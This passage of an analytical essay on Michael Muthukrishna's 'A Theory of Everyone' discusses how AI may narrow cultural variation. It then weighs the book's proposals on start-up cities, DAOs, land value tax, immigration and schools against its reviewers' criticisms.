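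Choosing what to research is harder to learn this way, because a proof checker can't detect that a model's first idea for a research project is dull. A model might keep reusing existing ideas, or rate its own work above something better, and get no clear signal that it had gone wrong. In evolutionary terms, it would produce too little variation and select badly from it.

*Embracing the Future of Humanity with Art & Artificial Intelligence* (Templeton World Charity Foundation, 2023) describes a public conversation, held shortly before the book came out, in which Muthukrishna made a related distinction. If history ran again, he said, people would probably rediscover atoms and the periodic table, but there would be no Mozart or Lana Del Rey. Mathematics belongs with the periodic table, because different people can reach the same result by different routes. Success in mathematics would therefore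 be weak evidence of success in art, customs or institutions, where there is no single answer to find and a society benefits from having many people try different things.

### Does AI widen or narrow variety?

Machines can affect all three ingredients of cultural evolution. A Go program adds variation when it finds a new move, a chatbot transmits knowledge, and a search engine or social media feed helps select which ideas people notice. Researchers disagree about how machines affect variation overall. Variation matters because the collective brain needs different ideas to recombine.

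*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that AI reduces cultural variation. Generative models approximate the distribution of what people have written and produce likely continuations, so they use common phrases and ideas too often and rare ones too seldom. When people rely on the output, their own work becomes more alike. Models trained on AI-generated material also tend to lose rare cases. The paper raises the possibility of a similar "cultural collapse" among humans, and argues that lower variance can slow cumulative cultural evolution.

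Henrich's formula for the change in skill per generation, −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*), shows why even a modest loss of variety could matter. Suppose that the number of learners *N* is 1,000, the copying loss α is 5 and the spread of results β is 1. Changing one or two of these at a time gives the following results:

| Change | Skill gained per generation |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| Twice as many learners | 3.2 |
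| Copying loss falls by a fifth | 3.5 |
| Spread falls by a fifth | 1.0 |
| Copying loss and spread both fall by a fifth | 2.0 |
| Spread falls by a third | about 0 |

AI could plausibly change all three quantities. A patient AI tutor would reduce the loss in copying, and easier access to other people's ideas would have an effect like adding learners. But if everyone received similar advice, the spread would shrink and fewer people would outdo the teacher. In this example, the harm from losing a fifth of the spread is about twice the benefit of doubling the number of learners.

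These figures are illustrative and do not come from the 2026 paper. They assume values for AI's effect on variety that would need to be measured in a real society. Henrich's model also does not include machines that make their own discoveries. If AI sometimes does better than the best human, as it did in Go, it supplies the exceptional results that drive progress in the model.

The Go study doesn't settle the matter, because new moves don't show that players' ideas vary. A move can be new to the game even if everybody now plays it. A society might improve quickly as everyone adopted a machine's discoveries, then slow down because it had fewer different ideas left to combine. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to track both the quality of people's ideas and how much those ideas differ, preferably for years.

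The safeguard in the 2026 paper's title is group selection, the process by which more successful groups grow or other groups copy them. If heavy reliance on AI makes a group less inventive, groups that use it more carefully should eventually overtake it. Muthukrishna makes a similar argument against a contented, stable society, which he expects more ambitious rivals to outcompete. But group selection requires differences between groups, so it would offer little protection if people everywhere consulted the same few models. Even where it worked, some groups would have to fall behind before others learned from their mistake.

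### Muthukrishna's later views

In the 2024 lecture, Muthukrishna described himself as "pretty bullish on AI". The host, the biologist Rob Brooks, complained that ChatGPT steered him towards writing like an American middle manager, and Muthukrishna agreed it was a real problem. He cited *Which Humans?*, a paper by some of his collaborators, which found that ChatGPT answers questions like someone from a Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic society. He said that learning from similar AI agents might help people coordinate, for example when a husband and wife each consult an AI therapist, but might also squash cultural diversity.

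Muthukrishna answered that AI need not stay so uniform, because developers can tune different agents to different people. This might preserve differences in style and values, but it would preserve less variety in ideas if all the agents ran on the same underlying model and shared its blind spots.

Tuning AI to the individual could even interfere with the collective brain. Muthukrishna is enthusiastic about using AI to find out what "people like me" do, because most studies report averages and nobody is average. That is sensible for choosing a diet. But in the same lecture he said that the solutions to people's problems are in other people's heads, and that they find them by talking to those they disagree with. An assistant that mostly looks for similar people would make those conversations less likely.

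He also hopes that AI will improve education. He argued that schools teach barely any mathematics from the twentieth century, and that young people need longer and longer to learn enough to start adult life. AI could help work out what the next generation needs to know when so much information is already in their pockets. Muthukrishna has a commercial interest here through his company in this field, the London School of Artificial Intelligence, which he told the audience about.

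According to LSE's *AI in education* (2025), a more cautious paper he co-wrote the following year rejects the idea that AI alone can be a "silver bullet" for unequal and underperforming schools. The paper contrasts the failure of One Laptop Per Child, a project to give children cheap computers, with Uruguay's Plan Ceibal, which combined technology with teacher training and institutional reform. This is closer to cultural evolution than the hope that an AI tutor will fix schools, because a new tool has to fit the habits and institutions of the people using it.

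By the end of 2025 Muthukrishna was giving inequality between countries much more attention. He was the principal author of *The Next Great Divergence*, a report for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025) explains that the title refers to the Great Divergence two centuries ago, when the Industrial Revolution left many regions behind. According to UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), the report warns that unmanaged AI could widen gaps in economic performance, people's capabilities and systems of government, because countries start from unequal positions. Gulf News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor* says a survey for the report in 21 countries nevertheless found widespread optimism about AI, especially in developing countries.

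Under the theory, AI could either narrow or widen the gaps between countries. Cheap access to the world's knowledge should help most where teachers and libraries are scarce, since it connects more people to the collective brain. But countries with good schools, reliable electricity and capable governments can use that knowledge sooner, so their lead may grow.

Muthukrishna had already discussed ownership in the 2024 lecture, when an audience member asked whether it mattered that a small, wealthy group was getting most of the benefits of AI. He called it "a massive problem" and said that if a few people own the technology and it drives other businesses out, everyone else could end up in something like serfdom. Ownership distinguishes machine learning from the older lines of information, because a company can own a model, decide what it passes on and cut off anyone who does not pay, while nobody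 owns a population's genes or its culture as a whole.

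## The future the book foresees, its proposals and its reviewers

Part two opens with two possible futures, in a passage Muthukrishna read aloud to Italia. In the first, energy returns keep falling until large societies of strangers can no longer hold together. Bills, food and transport become more expensive. People retreat into ever smaller groups that fight over what is left, and come to see free speech and liberal democracy as ideals from a richer age. In the second, people learn to make democracy work among competing cultural groups, and everyone gets a fair chance to compete for wealth. A burst of invention leads to fusion power, and humans then spread through the galaxy.

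Muthukrishna thinks the world is already heading for the first future, but that the outcome "is a choice". He also thinks the choice has a deadline, because developing a new energy source takes energy. A society that burned its best fuels without replacing them might never get another chance.

This is a good reason to act early even if the decline is slow, but many outcomes are possible between the two futures. A world that ran on solar, nuclear power and batteries, grew slowly and never colonised another star would fit neither. It could also avoid the trap by using power from its solar panels to make more panels.

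Most of the book's proposals serve the law of energy indirectly. Reforms to tax, immigration and schools would get more people working on energy problems and ease the divisions that stop people from cooperating. Muthukrishna told Behavioral Scientist that nobody knows who the next Einstein will be, so the best way to get a breakthrough such as fusion is to give as many people as possible a fair start.

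### Start-up cities

According to the law of evolution, societies evolve mostly without a designer. Start-up cities would still give people some choice over their future, because people can design the trials without having to know the results. Muthukrishna told Carroll that it is very hard to rewrite a constitution or change a tax code overnight, but that cities with more autonomy could try new rules and learn from one another. Other places would copy what worked, and the failures would stay small.

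He compares this to the American states, which the judge Louis Brandeis called laboratories of democracy, and to the Catholic Church, which let the Jesuits do things their own way and eventually had a Jesuit pope. His models for cities are Hong Kong, which he calls an engine of development for China, and Singapore. He chose these examples after they had succeeded, however, and judging the method would also require knowing how many self-governing cities failed.

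The idea resembles the "charter cities" that the economist Paul Romer proposed for developing countries. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The new authoritarian metropolises*, venture capitalists have since turned Romer's idea into plans for privately run cities, governed by corporate boards instead of elected politicians. Muthukrishna's version does not require this, since a more autonomous city can still elect its council. But somebody has to decide which experiments have succeeded, and a board might judge them by profits rather than by the rents that residents would consider.

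Sophie McBain, who reviewed the book for the Guardian, objects that start-up cities rely on people being more mobile than they are. Her objection weakens the idea that good rules can be selected by cities competing for residents. It applies less to selection by copying, because a government can adopt a successful city's rules without anyone moving there.

But if people cannot easily leave, it matters more who suffers from the failures. Muthukrishna calls Silicon Valley "a graveyard of failure", and admitted to Carroll that America's approach is terrible for individuals even though it makes the country richer. Unlike a company's founder, a child whose city tries a bad school system has not chosen the risk, so start-up cities would need national guarantees of basic services and a quick way to abandon a failed experiment.

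### Programmable politics

Muthukrishna's most futuristic proposal is to run some political institutions as software. According to AIPT, he suggests decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) as models for government. A DAO keeps its rules on a blockchain, a record shared across many computers, so that no single official can alter them. Members propose changes and vote on them, and the software applies those that pass.

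In his Religion & Liberty review, Padden takes "programmable politics" to mean that people could choose which laws govern an online transaction. For example, a buyer and a seller in different countries might agree on refund rules before trading. This would serve the law of cooperation by helping strangers work together without trusting the same officials. It would also serve the law of evolution, because people can easily copy and revise software.

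AIPT's reviewer raises three objections. The most serious, taken from the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, is that it is hard to say who owns a DAO or who is responsible for what it does. An early investment fund called The DAO ran into this problem in 2016, when someone used a flaw in its code to take cryptocurrency worth tens of millions of dollars. If the code was the law, the withdrawal was legal. But most users of Ethereum, the blockchain on which the fund ran, agreed to alter the record and return the money. They settled the dispute by the political judgement that the software was supposed to replace.

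The reviewer also objects that blockchains use a great deal of energy, which would be a problem for a book about energy. This is true of Bitcoin, whose computers compete by doing enormous numbers of calculations. But Ethereum cut its electricity use by more than 99% by changing its design in 2022, so the objection no longer applies to blockchains in general.

The third objection is based on Sidewalk Toronto, a "smart city" project that Google's parent company, Alphabet, abandoned after questions arose about surveillance and governance. The project is weak evidence against voting by software, because it was not a DAO. It is more relevant to start-up cities, where a company that runs the sensors and services could gain power over residents who never voted for it.

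Bayesian Investor reports that the book suggests blockchains might make nations obsolete, and finds the claim not well enough supported. A blockchain can record a vote to repair a road, but people still have to repair it, and someone the voters trust has to confirm that they did. Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) might be useful for managing shared funds or online communities, but that is far from replacing a state.

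### A tax on land

Muthukrishna distinguishes creating wealth from appropriating it. In his view, the founder of Amazon created wealth by making shopping more efficient, while a family that has collected rent on the same land for centuries provides nothing in return. He told Carroll that people mind unfairness more than inequality and want rewards to match what they put in.

He also connects wealth to the law of energy, because money lets its owner decide how society uses energy. When fortunes pass to heirs, that control passes to people who may have no talent for using it. According to AIPT, the book therefore proposes very high taxes on generational wealth. But Muthukrishna told Carroll that estate taxes run into problems because rich people plan around them or move their money abroad, and parents want to provide for their children. He prefers a tax on the value of land because land cannot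 be moved abroad.

Most taxes distort behaviour. An income tax makes extra work less rewarding, and a sales tax discourages people from buying things. A land value tax applies only to the value of the land, not any buildings on it. Since nobody produces land, taxing it does not reduce the supply.

Suppose a building would bring in *B* a year in extra rent and cost *C* a year. If a tax takes a share *t* of that rent, building is worthwhile only when

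(1 − *t*)*B* > *C*

With a land tax, the owner pays the same whether the plot is empty or not, so building is worthwhile whenever *B* > *C*, just as with no tax. If *B* is £10,000 and *C* is £8,000, a 25% tax on the building's rent stops the project, but a land tax does not. A land tax also makes it expensive to leave a valuable plot empty, so Muthukrishna expects it to ease housing shortages.

Muthukrishna thinks the tax would need something like a revolution, because middle-class people own land and expect to lose from it. He argues that they don't realise how little they own compared with the 25,000 people who, by his figures, own half of Britain. But owning half of the country's area doesn't mean owning half of its land value, since an acre of moorland is worth far less than an acre of London.

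Homeowners also have good reason to worry. If a plot earns £10,000 a year and investors expect a 5% return, it sells for about £200,000. An annual tax of £8,000 leaves £2,000 a year, and the price falls to about £40,000. The owner loses £160,000 at once, even if she bought the plot last year with after-tax wages. Abolishing income tax would help her if she is still working, but not if she has retired.

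Muthukrishna suggests trying the tax in start-up cities. That would avoid much of the opposition, because a new city has few existing owners. For the same reason, success there would not show how to introduce the tax in London. He also told Carroll that the tax could replace income, sales and capital gains taxes and still pay for the American military and Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. He gave no figures, and a land tax cannot raise more than the land's total rent, so a partial switch would be much easier to defend.

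One commenter on Carroll's page worried that the tax would push owners of wild land to build on it. The tax would be low where nobody wants to build, but a forest on the edge of a growing town would need an exemption.

Carolyn Gover, then a master's student in cognitive anthropology at Oxford, supports bold action on inequality but objects to the book's claim that billionaires' wealth matches their contribution to society. She thinks this ignores the exploitation often involved in getting so rich. Muthukrishna could class such gains as appropriation, as he already does with monopoly profits, but his proposed land tax would not recover them. The tax deals well with landlords but leaves other sources of unearned wealth mostly alone, and a billionaire who owned shares and little land could gain a great deal from the end of income tax.

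### The umbrella model of immigration

Muthukrishna's immigration policy is a response to what he calls the paradox of diversity. Newcomers bring ideas that a society can combine with its own. In his 2024 lecture in Sydney, he gave the example of Hawaiian pizza, which a Greek immigrant in Toronto invented after working in a Chinese restaurant that served sweet-and-sour food. But people who do not share a language, or who disagree about whether men and women can work together, find it hard to exchange ideas.

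He compared four ways of managing this in his interview with Greenberg:

| Model | Country | Approach | Muthukrishna's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hyphen | France | Everyone is simply French, and origins are a private matter | Works only if immigrants come in small numbers, want to assimilate and meet a warm welcome |
| Mosaic | Canada | Communities keep their own ways of life | Likely to crack when resources are short |
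| Melting pot | United States | Everyone blends into a shared identity | Mostly works, but some cultures dominate and others do not blend |
| Umbrella | Australia comes closest | The country selects immigrants and helps them settle | Best balance of diversity and cohesion |

The umbrella model treats immigration somewhat like hiring for a company. The country awards points for age and education, and changes its list of preferred occupations as its needs change. It also builds enough homes, schools and hospitals that residents do not have to compete with newcomers for them. The model serves the law of cooperation by keeping conditions positive-sum, and the law of innovation by bringing in new ideas.

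When Greenberg asked what this had to do with the theory, Muthukrishna replied that people carry the norms of the society in which they grew up. Germans and Scandinavians tend to say they would not lie to protect a friend who had hit a child while speeding, but Latin Americans are much more willing to. Institutions that depend on impartial rules may therefore work less well if many newcomers do not share those norms.

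But the points system does not measure norms, and a 30-year-old engineer might hold any view about lying for friends. A country could test people's values or select by nationality, but Muthukrishna warns that talk of right and wrong immigrants easily becomes racist. The book also gives evidence against selecting by nationality. According to a passage that Bayesian Investor quotes, after the 1924 Immigration Act set American quotas by national origin, patents and other signs of innovation fell by 68% in industries where the affected immigrants, such as Italians and Jews, had worked. The theory is a better argument for helping immigrants adapt after they arrive than for the points system.

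McBain objects that the argument considers only the host country's side. Muthukrishna has a partial answer. He told Greenberg that the "brain drain" of skilled people from poorer countries is often not a real problem, because emigrants keep links with home and competition for places abroad encourages more people at home to get qualifications. That can be true of software engineers, but it does little to help a district that has lost its only surgeon.

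Refugees are a harder case because a country cannot choose them by skill without defeating the purpose of asylum. Muthukrishna accepts that they need a humanitarian approach. In the Sydney lecture he called the way Australia leaves some refugees waiting for years "unconscionable", but praised the five-day course in Australian life that others take before they arrive. He told of a man who asked a resettlement service for help but refused to deal with a woman. All the volunteers were women, and on the third day he accepted their help. Muthukrishna thinks a society should insist on its few non-negotiable norms in this way, while leaving people free to cook and worship as they like.

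AIPT's reviewer doubts that such help could cover millions of people displaced by climate change, particularly if energy is as scarce as Muthukrishna says. This is a serious gap, because Muthukrishna told Carroll that he entered the field partly because he worried about what would happen if rising seas drove a million Bangladeshis into India.

### Schools

Muthukrishna's model for education is Estonia. Its students do better on the OECD's PISA tests than those of any other Western country, although it spends less per student than the OECD average. When Estonia regained independence in 1991, only half the country had telephones. The government later connected schools to the internet and trained teachers to use computers. Schools have a lot of freedom to try things, and teachers can earn more by sharing what works. This applies the law of evolution to schools, as start-up cities apply it to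 government.

Some of the experiments are radical. Estonia has tried a mathematics course based on Conrad Wolfram's ideas, in which students learn what a derivative means and leave most of the calculation to a computer. Another trial moves instruction to the home so that students can practise in class with a teacher's help. An Estonian mother commented on Carroll's page that she was neglecting her own university studies to help her child with homework. This is only one parent's experience, but home instruction could clearly favour children whose parents have time to help.

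Estonia's scores do not show that autonomy caused its success. Singapore scores even higher with a centrally planned curriculum, and according to Bayesian Investor, the book recommends that American schools copy Singapore's mathematics curriculum. Autonomy and copying are compatible if schools experiment first and then widely adopt the best methods, but in that case careful testing matters more than autonomy itself.

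Bayesian Investor also describes a more speculative idea, that teaching formal logic much earlier might raise intelligence. Muthukrishna's evidence begins with the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who told people in Uzbekistan that bears are white where it snows, and that it snows in Novaya Zemlya. He then asked what colour the bears there were. People who had been to school said white. Many of those who had never been to school said they didn't know, or that they had once seen a brown one. Muthukrishna's team found a similar pattern in southern Africa with a question about boats made of sand.

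Greenberg suggested that the unschooled people may simply have rejected a strange premise, and Muthukrishna largely agreed that they were unused to hypothetical questions. School seems to teach people the valuable skill of reasoning from premises they have not checked. But these experiments cannot show whether starting logic lessons earlier would make people more intelligent.

The book also proposes a school day that matches adult working hours. AIPT's reviewer points out that this does little for parents who work long or irregular shifts, though it would help many others.

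### Do the proposals follow from the theory?

Muthukrishna told Nesterak that the proposals come out of the theory but are not the only conclusions one could draw from it. Some of them could be justified even if the theory were wrong. Henry George argued for the land tax in 1879, and the economic argument for it does not depend on an account of cultural evolution. Points-based immigration and flipped classrooms also have independent justifications.

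The theory better supports the general strategy of running many small trials and copying the ones that succeed. If nobody can design a good society from scratch, governments should allow for mistakes and learn from them. But the theory doesn't determine how much risk residents should bear, or how to weigh a migrant's interests against a citizen's. AIPT's reviewer makes a similar complaint about inheritance, where the main difficulties are political and ethical.

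The same premises can also support different policies. Someone who accepts that scarcity causes conflict could argue for limiting immigration until more houses are built, or for admitting more immigrants to build them.

### What reviewers made of it

Lionel Page, an economist at the University of Queensland, gives the most favourable academic verdict in *Review of ‘A theory of everyone’ by Michael Muthukrishna* (2024). He thinks the book may come as close as possible to the unification of natural and social science that the biologist E. O. Wilson called for in 1998. He also praises its independence from party lines. The proposals partly support this, since the book combines a tax on landowners with selective immigration and enthusiasm for billionaires. That does not make it neutral, however, and AIPT's reviewer complains that its solutions work only for readers who share Muthukrishna's ideas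 about wealth creation and career success.

Gover, writing in an Oxford anthropology journal, praises the book as accessible, especially to anthropologists who know little about evolutionary science, but finds some of its many analogies unnecessary. She wanted more about the shortcomings of a field that still has to overcome its roots in Social Darwinism, the misuse of evolutionary ideas to justify social hierarchies. Quillette's reviewer, writing for a magazine often critical of progressive orthodoxy, welcomes the book's optimism and its vision of an interplanetary species as a check on excessive pessimism.

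Bayesian Investor, a blogger who had already read Henrich and written about cultural influences on IQ, found little new in the book and thought it read like a collection of blog posts. Readers new to the field may well get more from part one, and that could explain much of the disagreement about it.

McBain and Padden's deeper criticism is that the theory neglects goods other than energy and production, such as care and art. Padden, who reviewed the book for the magazine of the Acton Institute, a religious free-market think tank, enjoyed it but thinks it may reduce the human good to its material part. He points to the book's discussion of marriage, which calls the norm of monogamy "an evolutionary mystery", and asks whether monogamy is a case where life doesn't fit the theory. He also argues that people have spiritual needs that no amount of energy can meet.

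Muthukrishna told Carroll that abundant energy matters because it frees people for everything that makes life worthwhile, such as travel, good food and time with friends. Care also matters more in his theory than his proposals suggest, because there would be no collective brain without it. In the account of human evolution he gave Greenberg, babies with big brains are born helpless, mothers need others to help raise them, and grandmothers pass on what they know.

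The criticism is therefore stronger against part two, where Muthukrishna judges contributions largely by the wealth they create. Someone who looks after a disabled parent for ten years creates little wealth and may invent nothing. The theory can explain why societies need people to care for children, who will carry a society's knowledge forward, but it gives much less reason to value caring for someone who won't carry it forward.
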